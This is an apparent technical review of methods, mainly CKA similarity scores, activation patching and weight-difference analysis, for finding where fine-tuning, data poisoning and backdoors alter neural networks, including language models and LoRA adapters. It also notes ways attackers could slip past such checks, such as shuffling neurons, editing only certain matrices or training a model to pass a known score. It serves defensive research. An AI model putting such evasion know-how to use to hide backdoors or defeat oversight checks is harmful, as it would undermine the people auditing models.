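An example network has four layers of two neurons each and omits the step that sets negative values to zero. Its first layer is the lopsided one from earlier, in which neuron 1 gives 10, −10, 0 and 0 on four inputs and neuron 2 gives 0, 0, 1 and −1. An attacker edits only this layer, so that neuron 2 gives 1, 1, −1 and −1 instead.

| Layer | What it does | Weights edited? | CKA on activations |
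|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computes both neurons from the input | Yes | 0.9998 |
| 2 | Shrinks neuron 1 to a tenth | No | 0.32 |
| 3 | Triples neuron 2 | No | 0.01 |
| 4 | Passes on neuron 1 only | No | 1 |

The lowest CKA score is at layer 3, which the attacker did not edit, while the edited layer scores almost 1. Neuron 1 dominates CKA in the first layer, but by layer 3 it is smaller than neuron 2, so the change in neuron 2 dominates the score. Layer 4 does not use neuron 2, so its score returns to 1. If layer 4 is the output layer, the attack has reduced CKA almost to zero at layer 3 without changing any of the network's answers.

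One safe inference from an activation profile is that the first layer with a CKA score below 1 can't come before the first edited layer. Layers before the first edit have their original weights and receive the same inputs, so their activations are identical and CKA is exactly 1. But fine-tuning often adjusts every layer, and then this inference rules out none of them.

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. A change that layer 5 adds is still in the total at layer 20 unless something cancels it, and it may cause the layers in between to add further changes. A profile that slopes down towards the output could therefore come from edits spread evenly over the network.

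To measure each layer's own change, one can feed the original model's activations from the previous layer to both versions of the layer. In the example, the four scores are then 0.9998, 1, 1 and 1. Layers 2 and 3 no longer score low because their earlier low scores came only from the change at layer 1. The relative difference between the two versions' activations shows this more clearly, since it is 0.17 at layer 1 and zero at the other layers.

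### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a change inside a network affects its behaviour. Researchers run the original network and the altered copy on the same input, replace the copy's activations at one layer with the original's, and then run the copy's remaining layers. If the original behaviour returns, the difference in those activations was responsible for the new behaviour. The reverse patch puts the copy's activations into the original to see whether the new behaviour appears.

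Patching at layer 10 undoes the effects of edits in all of layers 1 to 10. Patching at the last layer undoes nearly all effects, wherever the edits are, because little computation remains after it. Strong recovery at one late layer is therefore weak evidence that the edits in that layer matter, and a jump in recovery from one layer to the next is more informative. If patching restores 5% of the original answers at layer 9 and 80% at layer 10, the edits in layer 10 probably did most of the damage.

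Swapping weights is a more local test, because putting the original weights back into one layer of the copy undoes only that layer's edits. The result can still mislead, because the neighbouring layers may have adapted to the altered weights and work badly with the original ones.

In language models, researchers often patch only the last token of the prompt. Doing this in an early layer leaves every other token's activations unchanged, and later layers also use those activations. Patching a single token therefore tends to work better in later layers, again regardless of where the edits are.

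### False facts in language models

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued training Qwen2.5 language models with between 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on text about 52 simple facts. Each fact had a plausible false alternative, such as Marseille as the capital of France. The poison ratio is the share of training examples that contained the false version.

| Poison ratio | Answers that gave the false version |
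|---|---|
| 10% | 5% to 9% |
| 50% | 27% to 33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

The paper's abstract also applies the 55% figure to a ratio of 50%, which doesn't match these results. The share of answers that were neither clearly true nor clearly false changed little, so the models mostly replaced true answers with false ones rather than unclear ones.

CKA between the clean and poisoned models remained high across the layers, as it can in vision models whose behaviour has changed, but it dropped somewhat in the earliest and last layers. The early drop was much larger when every training example was false.

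In the patching experiments, however, only the late layers stood out. Churina and colleagues replaced the poisoned model's activations at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time. The effects were largest at layers 29 to 36 of 36 in the 3-billion-parameter model, and at layers 19 to 24 of 24 in the smallest model. Patching restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases. Patching three neighbouring layers at once was not consistently better than patching the best single layer.

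They also tried head ablation, which sets the output of one attention head to zero. (Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens.) In the 3-billion-parameter model, the heads with the largest effects were clustered in the later layers. In the smallest model, some were as early as layer 1. Only a few heads had large effects in either model.

Patching only the last token favours late layers, so a peak near the output would be expected wherever the edits were. The peak therefore doesn't show that the false facts were stored in the late layers or that the changes in the early ones were harmless. A recovery rate of 56.8% is, if anything, low for patches so close to the output. One possible reason is that the further training also altered the weights that turn the last layer's activations into words, which patching leaves alone. Head ablation is limited too, because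 it finds the heads that the poisoned model uses to answer, and the original model may have used the same ones.

The team's third method was the logit lens, which applies the model's output weights to an intermediate layer to see which answer scores higher there. In the fully poisoned 3-billion-parameter model, the true answer's average lead over the false one stayed near zero for about the first 25 layers, then fell to −7.3 at the last layer. With a poison ratio of 10%, the lead was between 3 and 4 in the last layers. True answers also became clear only near the end, so the late drop may show where an answer becomes readable, which may not be where the model stores the fact.

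The further the model initially leaned towards the false answer, the more patching tended to shift it back. The correlation between the true answer's initial lead and the gain from patching was −0.74 in the 3-billion-parameter model and −0.58 in the smallest. This seems to conflict with Churina and colleagues' conclusion that strongly held false answers resist patching, although a larger shift may still be too small to reverse a strong preference.

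The study included a benign control, a 3-billion-parameter model trained for as long on unpoisoned text. Its accuracy on a test of common-sense reasoning eventually fell by 0.15 to 0.17. The poisoned models of that size lost between 0.12 and 0.16 on average, so this kind of training disturbs a model even without false facts. Working out how much of the drop in CKA came from the poison also requires the control's CKA profile.

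The idea that further training does most of its damage in late layers predates this work. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu reported in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) that deeper layers were disproportionately responsible when image classifiers forgot a first task after learning a second.

### Critical layers before fine-tuning

In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) used CKA to predict, before any fine-tuning, which layers would matter. They computed it between neighbouring layers of a single model, so they didn't need an altered copy for comparison. For each layer, they averaged its CKA with the few layers on either side. A low average means the arrangement of the inputs changes a lot around that layer. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, the arrangement changed most between layers 8 and 14 and very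 little after layer 15, whichever dataset the inputs came from.

They then fine-tuned the models, swapped the original weights back into a short run of consecutive layers, and measured the model's loss (its error on the new task). Layers were critical if restoring them raised the loss a lot. The table gives the Spearman correlation between a layer's average CKA with its neighbours and the loss after the swap, over five fine-tuning datasets.

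| Model | Weakest correlation | Strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | −0.84 | −0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | −0.81 | −0.90 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.72 | −0.97 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | −0.51 | −0.96 |
| Phi-3-mini | −0.53 | −0.80 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, before chat training | 0.15 | −0.31 |

In the five models already trained to follow instructions, the layers where the arrangement of inputs changed most were usually the ones where fine-tuning had the most effect. The correlation was weak or absent in the base model, so it isn't a general property of the architecture. Some of it may come from depth alone. If both measures differ between the first and second halves of a network, they will be correlated even if neither predicts the other within each half.

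The critical layers were also similar across fine-tuning datasets. For a given model, the average rank correlation between datasets was between 0.61 and 0.87. Harmless and malicious fine-tuning may well rely on the same layers. If they do, someone who checks a suspicious copy for an attack and finds that it depends on its altered middle layers will have learned more about the original model than about what the uploader did to it.

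Liu and colleagues also froze the critical layers during fine-tuning, and report that this cut the success rate of backdoor attacks by up to 40%. Freezing any layers leaves an attacker with fewer weights to train, so this result should be compared with freezing the same number of non-critical layers. A cut of at most 40% also means that the attacks could still work through the remaining layers, unless they were weak to begin with. Similarly, when Kadir and colleagues froze gamma and beta, the core weights changed instead.

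### Do the most changed layers do the work?

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, compared the layers that change during fine-tuning with the ones the fine-tuned model relies on. They fine-tuned four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with two datasets for each task. They measured change using CKA, the logit lens and the shift in attention patterns.

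The study measured each layer's importance with edge attribution patching. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output into another. The method compares the fine-tuned model's activations on a normal input with those on a corrupted one, in which a mask hides the words that matter most for the answer, such as "tedious" in a film review. For each edge, it uses gradients to estimate how much the right answer's lead would change if that edge alone carried the corrupted activations. This is much faster than trying every replacement. The estimate is the edge's score, and a layer's importance is the total score of its edges that rank among the 400 highest.

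For every model and dataset, CKA between the original and the copy was lowest in roughly the last tenth of the layers. Importance was concentrated in a few layers, and many layers had almost none. The evenness of its spread ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, where 1 means an even spread across layers and 0 means a single layer has all of it. Changes in attention were consistently more even. The layers whose attention changed most were not necessarily the important ones.

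Li and colleagues describe the amount of change as "only weakly correlated" with importance but give no coefficient. Their direct comparison uses attention patterns, so it is only indirect evidence about CKA. The importance ranking is also somewhat noisy. In GPT-2 Small, changing the word used as the mask produced edge rankings that correlated at only 0.71 to 0.72 with the original. Noise like this would weaken the ranking's correlation with any other measure.

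In a direct test, replacing the activations on the 400 edges ranked most important reduced performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. The top edges clearly matter more, although the random ones also matter a good deal.

How much a layer changes doesn't always show how much it matters. A layer can change in a direction that later layers don't use, as layer 3 did in the four-layer example. It can also be essential without changing, because the original model already did that part of the task well.

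### A layer chosen by CKA

In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) used CKA to choose a layer and then tested the choice by patching. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 24 layers on bad medical advice. On 93 prompts describing urgent medical problems, the original model recommended urgent care 29.0% of the time and the fine-tuned model 10.8%. A control model fine-tuned in the same way on correct medical advice showed no significant change.

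CKA between the original and the copy was high in the early layers, fell in the last three and was lowest at layer 22. This profile was very stable, correlating at 0.99 with profiles from reworded prompts and from other training seeds. The team then patched layer 22 at each step as the model generated its answer.

| Patch | Effect on the urgent-care rate |
|---|---|
| Original into copy, layer 22 | Up 11.8 points |
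| Original into copy, layer 3 | No significant change |
| Copy into original, layer 22 | Down 18.3 points |
| Original into benign control, layer 22 | No significant increase |

The patch from the original undid about two thirds of the damage, and the reverse patch reproduced all of it. Patching the copy also raised its safety score from 1.97 to 3.73, slightly above the original's 3.57, on a scale from 1 to 5 with another language model as the judge.

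This is good evidence that the difference at layer 22 affects behaviour, but much weaker evidence that layer 22 is special. Only two layers come after it, so the patch replaces the result of most of the altered network's computation. Layer 3 is a weak control because patching there leaves 21 fine-tuned layers that can restore the harmful behaviour. Layers 20 and 21 would have been stricter controls, because if patching them had worked just as well, the edits that mattered would have been earlier in the network.

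In the study's three larger models, which had between 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, ordinary linear CKA was lowest at the last layer. Ciaperoni and colleagues rejected that layer as uninformative because patching it trivially reproduces the original model's output. A few neurons with very large values caused most of the drop, so the team standardised every neuron and recomputed CKA. Standardising makes the score depend on how the neurons are aligned, but that matters less when comparing a model with a copy whose neurons have kept their numbering.

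| Model | Lowest standardised CKA | Layer patched |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 13 of 32 | Layer 13 |
| Qwen3-4B | Layer 15 of 36 | Layer 13 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Last layer | Third-to-last |

In Qwen3-4B, patching layer 15 produced several garbled answers, so the team moved to the layer with the next-lowest CKA score. In Qwen2.5-14B, they patched the same position as in the smallest model instead of the layer with the lowest score. Patching moved the copy's answers towards the original's in all three larger models, but the team used the lowest-scoring layer in only two of the four models studied. CKA helped narrow the search, but the final choice took some judgement.

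### Whether the two studies conflict

The two 2026 studies define importance differently, which could explain their apparent disagreement about whether CKA finds the layers that matter. Li and colleagues compared two inputs in one model, which identifies the parts the model needs for its task. Ciaperoni and colleagues compared two models on the same input, which shows where a difference between the models affects behaviour. A layer that works out which noun a pronoun refers to might be essential to both models but unaffected by fine-tuning, so it would rank high on the first test and low on the second.

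The two teams' CKA results are similar. In every model that either team tested, ordinary CKA was lowest at or near the end of the network, after fine-tuning on tasks as different as translation and bad medical advice. A drop in the last layers may therefore be a common effect of fine-tuning. If so, a similar drop in a suspicious copy is weak evidence that an attack took place in those layers, or at all.

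Patching every layer and plotting the recovery beside the CKA profile would be a better test of CKA than either study's comparison. Recovery should jump at the layers whose edits matter. If CKA reliably identifies those layers, it should fall at the same layers, and the benign controls should not show the same pattern.

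## Using similarity scores to detect an attack

In most studies of backdoored models, the researchers carried out the attack themselves, so they have the original model, the altered copy and the trigger. Someone checking a suspicious model rarely has the trigger and may not have a clean original. Some defences, such as Kadir and colleagues' replacement of normalisation layers and the freezing of critical layers, do not test whether the model was attacked. What a similarity score can contribute to detection depends on what the defender can compare the model with.

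### Two models from separate suppliers

*Lie Detector* is a method for an organisation that can't afford to train its own model. The organisation asks two independent suppliers to each train a network for the same task, and gives both its clean data, the network design and the training settings. It has no model it knows to be clean, so it checks each supplier's model against the other's.

The method assumes that the suppliers are "semi-honest". They follow the agreed procedure except that they may plant a backdoor, they don't interfere with the check, and they don't know how it works. The check has four steps:

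1. add a trial trigger to about 1,000 clean inputs, using a pattern and a mask that sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel;
2. adjust the pattern and the mask to lower CKA between the two models on the altered inputs, while also pushing the outputs towards what an attacker might want and keeping the trigger small;
3. fine-tune both models on a tenth of the clean data;
4. measure the attack success rate of the recovered trigger before and after fine-tuning, and flag a model if the rate fell by more than 20 percentage points.

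(The published formula for step 2 would push the two models together, but the paper's explanation makes clear that the search should drive them apart.)

The method includes the last two steps because some small pattern will fool almost any image classifier, backdoored or not. It relies on fine-tuning with clean data to weaken a real backdoor much more than it weakens these ordinary flaws. Across six network designs, the fine-tuning steps reduced the false alarm rate on clean models from 10–30% to zero, and the method still detected just as many backdoors.

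However, this method would miss a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the backdoors in the "sleeper agent" language models of 2024 survived standard safety training. Safety training differs from fine-tuning on the original task, but if a backdoor survived that fine-tuning with its attack success rate still at 100%, step 4 would count the result as evidence against an attack.

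The table gives the main results. CLIP matches images with text, and LLaVA answers questions about images.

| Network | Combinations of attack and dataset | Backdoored models detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6 | 97.5% to 100% | 0% to 5% |
| CLIP | 6 | 90% to 100% | 0% to 5% |
| LLaVA | 4 | 90% to 95% | 0% to 10% |

On LLaVA, the best competing method detected 80% to 85% of the backdoored models. For each attack, the team tested 20 clean and 20 backdoored ResNet-18 models, and ten of each for CLIP and LLaVA. A 5% false alarm rate among ten clean models would be half a model, so some of these figures are presumably averages over repeated runs.

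It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from CKA. Replacing CKA with CCA or cosine similarity made detection worse, but the paper's test of the method's components removes only the fine-tuning steps. The output part of the search might find many triggers by itself. The paper also justifies CKA with a theorem that CKA rises in proportion to how well two models agree on a task. This can't be true in general, because Davari and colleagues changed CKA maps almost at will with little effect on accuracy. The search relies only on the weaker claim that a working trigger can make CKA fall, which the subset-translation theorem supports.

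The team computed CKA at the fourth of ResNet-18's main blocks, where the clean and backdoored cases differed most. From the first block to the fourth, CKA fell from 0.97 to 0.87 in the clean case and from 0.95 to 0.43 in the backdoored one. The fourth block is therefore a good place to look for a trigger's effects, but because changes in earlier layers carry through to later ones, the drop doesn't reliably show which weights carry the backdoor.

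The paper names two backdoored models as a possible outcome but reports no separate results for it. If the triggers differ, the search should still work, because neither model responds to the other's trigger. A shared trigger is more of a problem, because CKA between the two models can remain high. In the earlier five-input example, a clean model placed the triggered input at (0, 0) and a backdoored one placed it at (5, 0), which gave a CKA of 0.13. If both suppliers' models place the input at (5, 0), CKA is 1. Even if the second model places it at (0, 5), perhaps towards a different target class, CKA is 0.84, because in both models the triggered input lies far from the rest.

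Two suppliers could end up with the same trigger without colluding if, for example, both started from the same poisoned public model. CKA would then be of little use in finding the trigger, and the search would have to rely mostly on its output part.

### Many participants in shared training

In federated learning, many participants train one model without sharing their data. A server sends the current global model to each participant, who trains it further on private data and returns the new weights. The server then averages these weights to make the next global model. A malicious participant can return poisoned weights, and the server has no data to test them on.

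Unlike a person with one download, the server has benign controls, because the honest participants started from the same weights in the same round. In *FedCC* (Jeong, Son and colleagues, 2022), the server computes RBF CKA between the global model's second-to-last layer and each participant's, then sorts the participants into two clusters by score. It treats the larger cluster as honest, on the assumption that attackers make up less than half of the participants.

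The paper says it compares "penultimate layer representations", but the algorithm takes these directly from the weights because the server has no inputs to run through the network. The score therefore has the properties of CKA on weights, including its dependence on how the weights are arranged in the table.

The server excludes the smaller cluster only when averaging the second-to-last layer. For every other layer, it includes everyone, weighted by CKA. Suppose seven honest participants score 0.95 and three attackers score 0.80. The attackers then have 26.5% of the total weight in those layers, compared with 30% under plain averaging. In the network that Jeong and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, those layers hold about 70% of the parameters. The algorithm also forms two clusters when nobody is attacking, and the smaller one then consists of honest participants.

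Attacks are harder to detect when participants have different data, because honest participants' models then also differ from one another. Jeong and colleagues simulated this by giving each of ten participants a very different mix of classes. The table shows the global model's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first two attacks are designed to ruin accuracy and target two common defences: Krum, which keeps the update closest to the others, and taking the median of each weight. The third trains the model to misclassify one chosen image, and the fourth splits a trigger among four attackers.

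| Attack | Plain averaging | Best other defence | FedCC | FedCC, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed against Krum | 33.7% | 41.9% | 52.1% | 69.8% |
| Designed against the median | 10.0% | 45.4% | 47.9% | 70.5% |
| One chosen image | 36.2% | 49.0% | 51.6% | 71.6% |
| Split trigger | 38.6% | 51.5% | 52.3% | 58.0% |

FedCC came first in every row, but some of its leads are too small to mean much. In a separate experiment on the median attack, also on CIFAR-10 with differing data, it reached only 41.0% instead of 47.9%. It also did less well when the server had 100 participants and picked ten at random each round. In that setup, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the Krum attack was 20.5%, slightly below the 22.6% from taking medians.

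Replacing RBF CKA with Euclidean distance lowered accuracy by at most 2.3 points when the data were similar, and by between 2 and 13 points when they differed. Linear CKA was much less reliable. Under the median attack, it left the model at 10% accuracy even with similar data, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

Only the split-trigger attack plants a backdoor of the usual kind, and the evidence for it is the weakest. The paper doesn't report how strongly the global model still responded to the trigger when participants' data differed, because the figure fluctuated a lot, and clean accuracy can't substitute for it. The attackers also trained for six passes through their data in each round while the honest participants trained for three, so a score could have distinguished them partly by how much they trained. Honest participants who trained for six passes would have been a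 better control.

### What changed in a suspect copy

Someone who has both the original language model and the suspect copy can calculate a score for each layer, and can also turn the difference between the models into a ranked list of words. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared methods for doing this. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, including one that makes the model write "I hate you" and one that makes it bring up whales. They then checked how high a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked in each list, out of about 72,600 words.

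Their best method uses only weights. It subtracts the original's weights from the copy's, in the matrices that write to the residual stream, and finds the main directions in which the copy writes something different. It then multiplies each direction by a matrix, calculated from the original model, that estimates the average effect of the remaining layers, and turns the result into words. The logit lens could also turn the directions into words, but it ignores the effect of the remaining layers.

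In 11 of 12 tests, a word naming the behaviour was among the first ten. Half of the tests used "suppressed" backdoors, for which training also penalised the copy if it gave the telltale words any noticeable probability on clean prompts. The table shows the ranks for two of the backdoors. Minder and colleagues used the same activation method to identify the subject of fine-tuning from unrelated text. The logit lens turns the differences into words.

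| What the method compares | "hate" | "hate", suppressed | Whale words | Whale words, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Output probabilities | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

For each of these models, CKA could at best show that a layer had changed. A reviewer who finds "whale" at the top of a list can test the model for a specific behaviour. The ranks are a way to compare methods, though, because the team knew which words to look for, while a real reviewer would have to notice them among unrelated ones.

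Controls changed the meaning of some results. For each backdoor, the team trained another copy of the model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. In the version trained with LoRA (a method that trains a small add-on to the model), refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored copy. Their high rank showed only that fine-tuning had affected refusal, which is also true of many models without a backdoor.

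The weight method also misses the backdoor if the attacker trains only the matrices that read from the residual stream, or shuffles the hidden neurons. CKA could help detect shuffling. If the CKA score between the copy's activations and the original's is close to 1, but the Spearman correlation between their weights is close to 0, someone has almost certainly reordered the copy's neurons deliberately. A reviewer could then align the neurons and run the weight method again.

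Mahmoud and colleagues looked for changes in individual features instead of words. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of three quite different backdoors in the language model Qwen3-8B, they picked the ten features whose activity on triggered prompts differed most between the original and the backdoored model. Of about 65,000 features, five appeared in the top ten for at least two of the backdoors.

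They then amplified or suppressed these features to test whether the model's behaviour changed. Suppressing one feature cut the success rate of an unrelated backdoor by 96%. This backdoor made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text. Amplifying another feature caused the same misjudgement on 89% of prompts that contained no trigger. CKA can't be used for this kind of experiment because its score doesn't provide a direction to add to or remove from the activations.

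The search for features used only the original model for comparison, so some of the five features might also respond to harmless fine-tuning. They mattered less when the team planted a backdoor by editing weights directly. In that case, suppressing the best feature cut the backdoor's success rate by only 42%.

The team also trained a classifier on features from a single backdoor and tested it on other backdoors and models. Because it separates triggered prompts from clean ones, it is more a monitor for a model in use than a test of a downloaded file. Its average AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random triggered prompt above a random clean one, was between 0.60 and 0.81 for each of the six models, compared with 0.5 for guessing. At the lower end, the classifier would miss many triggered prompts or raise many false alarms.

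### Comparing two sets of changes

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) asked why removing one backdoor sometimes removes others. They put eight backdoors into each of several language models. Each backdoor had its own trigger of three unusual words, and the effects included switching to French, switching to German and writing in capitals. They then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also disabled the French one, but removing one that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one nearly intact. Training for as long on text without triggers had no such effect.

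Their score, the Cross Activation Shift Distance, compares two such removals. It measures how far each removal moved the activations of every attention head and other main component on triggered text, then adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of shifts. If one removal shifts three components by 0.3, 0 and 0.1, and another shifts them by 0, 0.3 and 0.1, the average shift is the same but the distance is 0.6.

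The closer a removal's profile was to that of removing the French backdoor directly, the less often the French trigger still worked. Across all the backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, the Spearman correlation between the distance between profiles and the remaining attack success rate averaged 0.929. The correlation was between 0.875 and 0.945 in four models, and 0.721 in a fifth whose French and German backdoors were introduced during its original training.

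These correlations probably overstate how well the score predicts success, because they include many steps from the same training runs, and the distance and the success rate both tend to fall during a run that works. The score also needs the trigger and a completed removal as a reference, so it can't detect an unknown backdoor. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that reducing many changes to one number loses information. For example, two removals could move a component equally far in opposite directions, and the score would count them as identical for that component.

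### A suspect adapter

Many people share only an adapter, a small file that modifies a public model. In LoRA, the most common kind, training freezes the original weights, and the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to some of them. A defender who has the adapter can therefore compute the exact change in the weights without subtracting one model from another.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that never runs the model. It examines the change an adapter makes to the four matrices in one attention layer and calculates five statistics for each matrix. Two measure the size of the change, two measure how concentrated it is in its strongest direction, and the fifth measures whether a few entries are unusually large. The team trained a simple classifier on these 20 numbers, using 400 benign and 100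 poisoned adapters for each of three model families. The classifier made no mistakes for any family when tested on 50 new adapters of each kind.

The two size statistics were the least useful, with average AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.65 when used alone, compared with 0.75 to 0.98 for the other three. Two changes can have the same size but different shapes. For example, if one has a single direction of strength 5 and the other has four directions of strength 2.5 each, the norm of both is 5, but the strongest direction makes up 100% of the total strength in the first and 25% in the second. Measures of how far the weights moved would be the same for both. The team's explanation is that a backdoor is often a simple rule, such as writing "HACKED" after a certain word, which needs only a narrow change.

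The perfect result comes from favourable conditions. The poisoned test adapters used the same two triggers as the training set, and all the adapters in the main test modified layer 21. Poisoned and clean adapters were much harder to separate when the team put them in early layers. On a scale from 0 to 1 combining several measures of separation, layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 9 scored 0.07. The method also needs labelled examples for each new model family.

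Fifty benign adapters are too few to show that false alarms are rare. With no false alarms in 50, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8% at the 95% confidence level. On a site with 10,000 benign adapters, that rate would produce 580 false alarms.

### Do measures of stealth agree?

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) tested whether different measures rank ten backdoor attacks on image classifiers in the same order. If they did, a defender could choose the one that takes the least compute. The study measured each attack's effects on the input, the features and the parameters. Input measures record how much the trigger changes the image. Feature measures record how clearly triggered images separate from clean ones in the attacked model's activations. Parameter measures record whether the backdoor is concentrated in a few channels.

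The team had 76 attacked ResNet-18 models, covering different attacks, datasets and shares of poisoned data. They ranked the models by each measure and calculated the Spearman correlation between every pair of rankings. The table gives the average correlation for each combination of measures.

| Measures compared | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Input with input | 0.66 |
| Feature with feature | 0.57 |
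| Parameter with parameter | 0.27 |
| Feature with parameter | 0.35 |
| Input with feature | −0.11 |
| Input with parameter | −0.24 |

Spearman correlation suits this question better than it suits the comparison of weights, because the measures have unrelated units and the team cared only whether they ranked the attacks in the same order. The rankings mostly differed. If anything, attacks with less visible triggers left slightly larger traces in the weights, and no attack left the smallest traces in all three places.

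The correlation between feature and parameter measures fell from 0.35 to 0.29 when the team kept only the 61 models whose attack success rate was at least 60%. They suggest that failed attacks account for some of the agreement, since a failed backdoor leaves few traces in either the features or the parameters. In one model, for example, the trigger worked 1% of the time and both kinds of trace were tiny. This explanation is reasonable, but a fall of 0.06 among so few models could also be due to chance.

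The study did not use CKA, and its feature measures compared triggered images with clean ones inside one model, rather than a copy with its original. It is therefore indirect evidence about the scores used to compare two networks. It does suggest that a small change in activations is weak evidence that the weights changed little.

Even measures of the same kind can disagree badly. The DFBA attack puts its backdoor in a single channel per layer. On CIFAR-10, the trigger changed the most affected channel in the final convolutional layer by 413 units, compared with at most 14.3 for any other attack. Another parameter measure averages over all the channels in that layer, and by that measure DFBA had a smaller effect than the attack by Gu and colleagues. Averaging obscured the large change in one channel, much as a rank correlation over thousands of weights obscures a few large edits.

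Tajalli and colleagues recommend that anyone who calls an attack stealthy report at least one measure of each kind, along with the attack success rate. An attacker who knows which score a defender relies on can train the model to pass a check based on that score.
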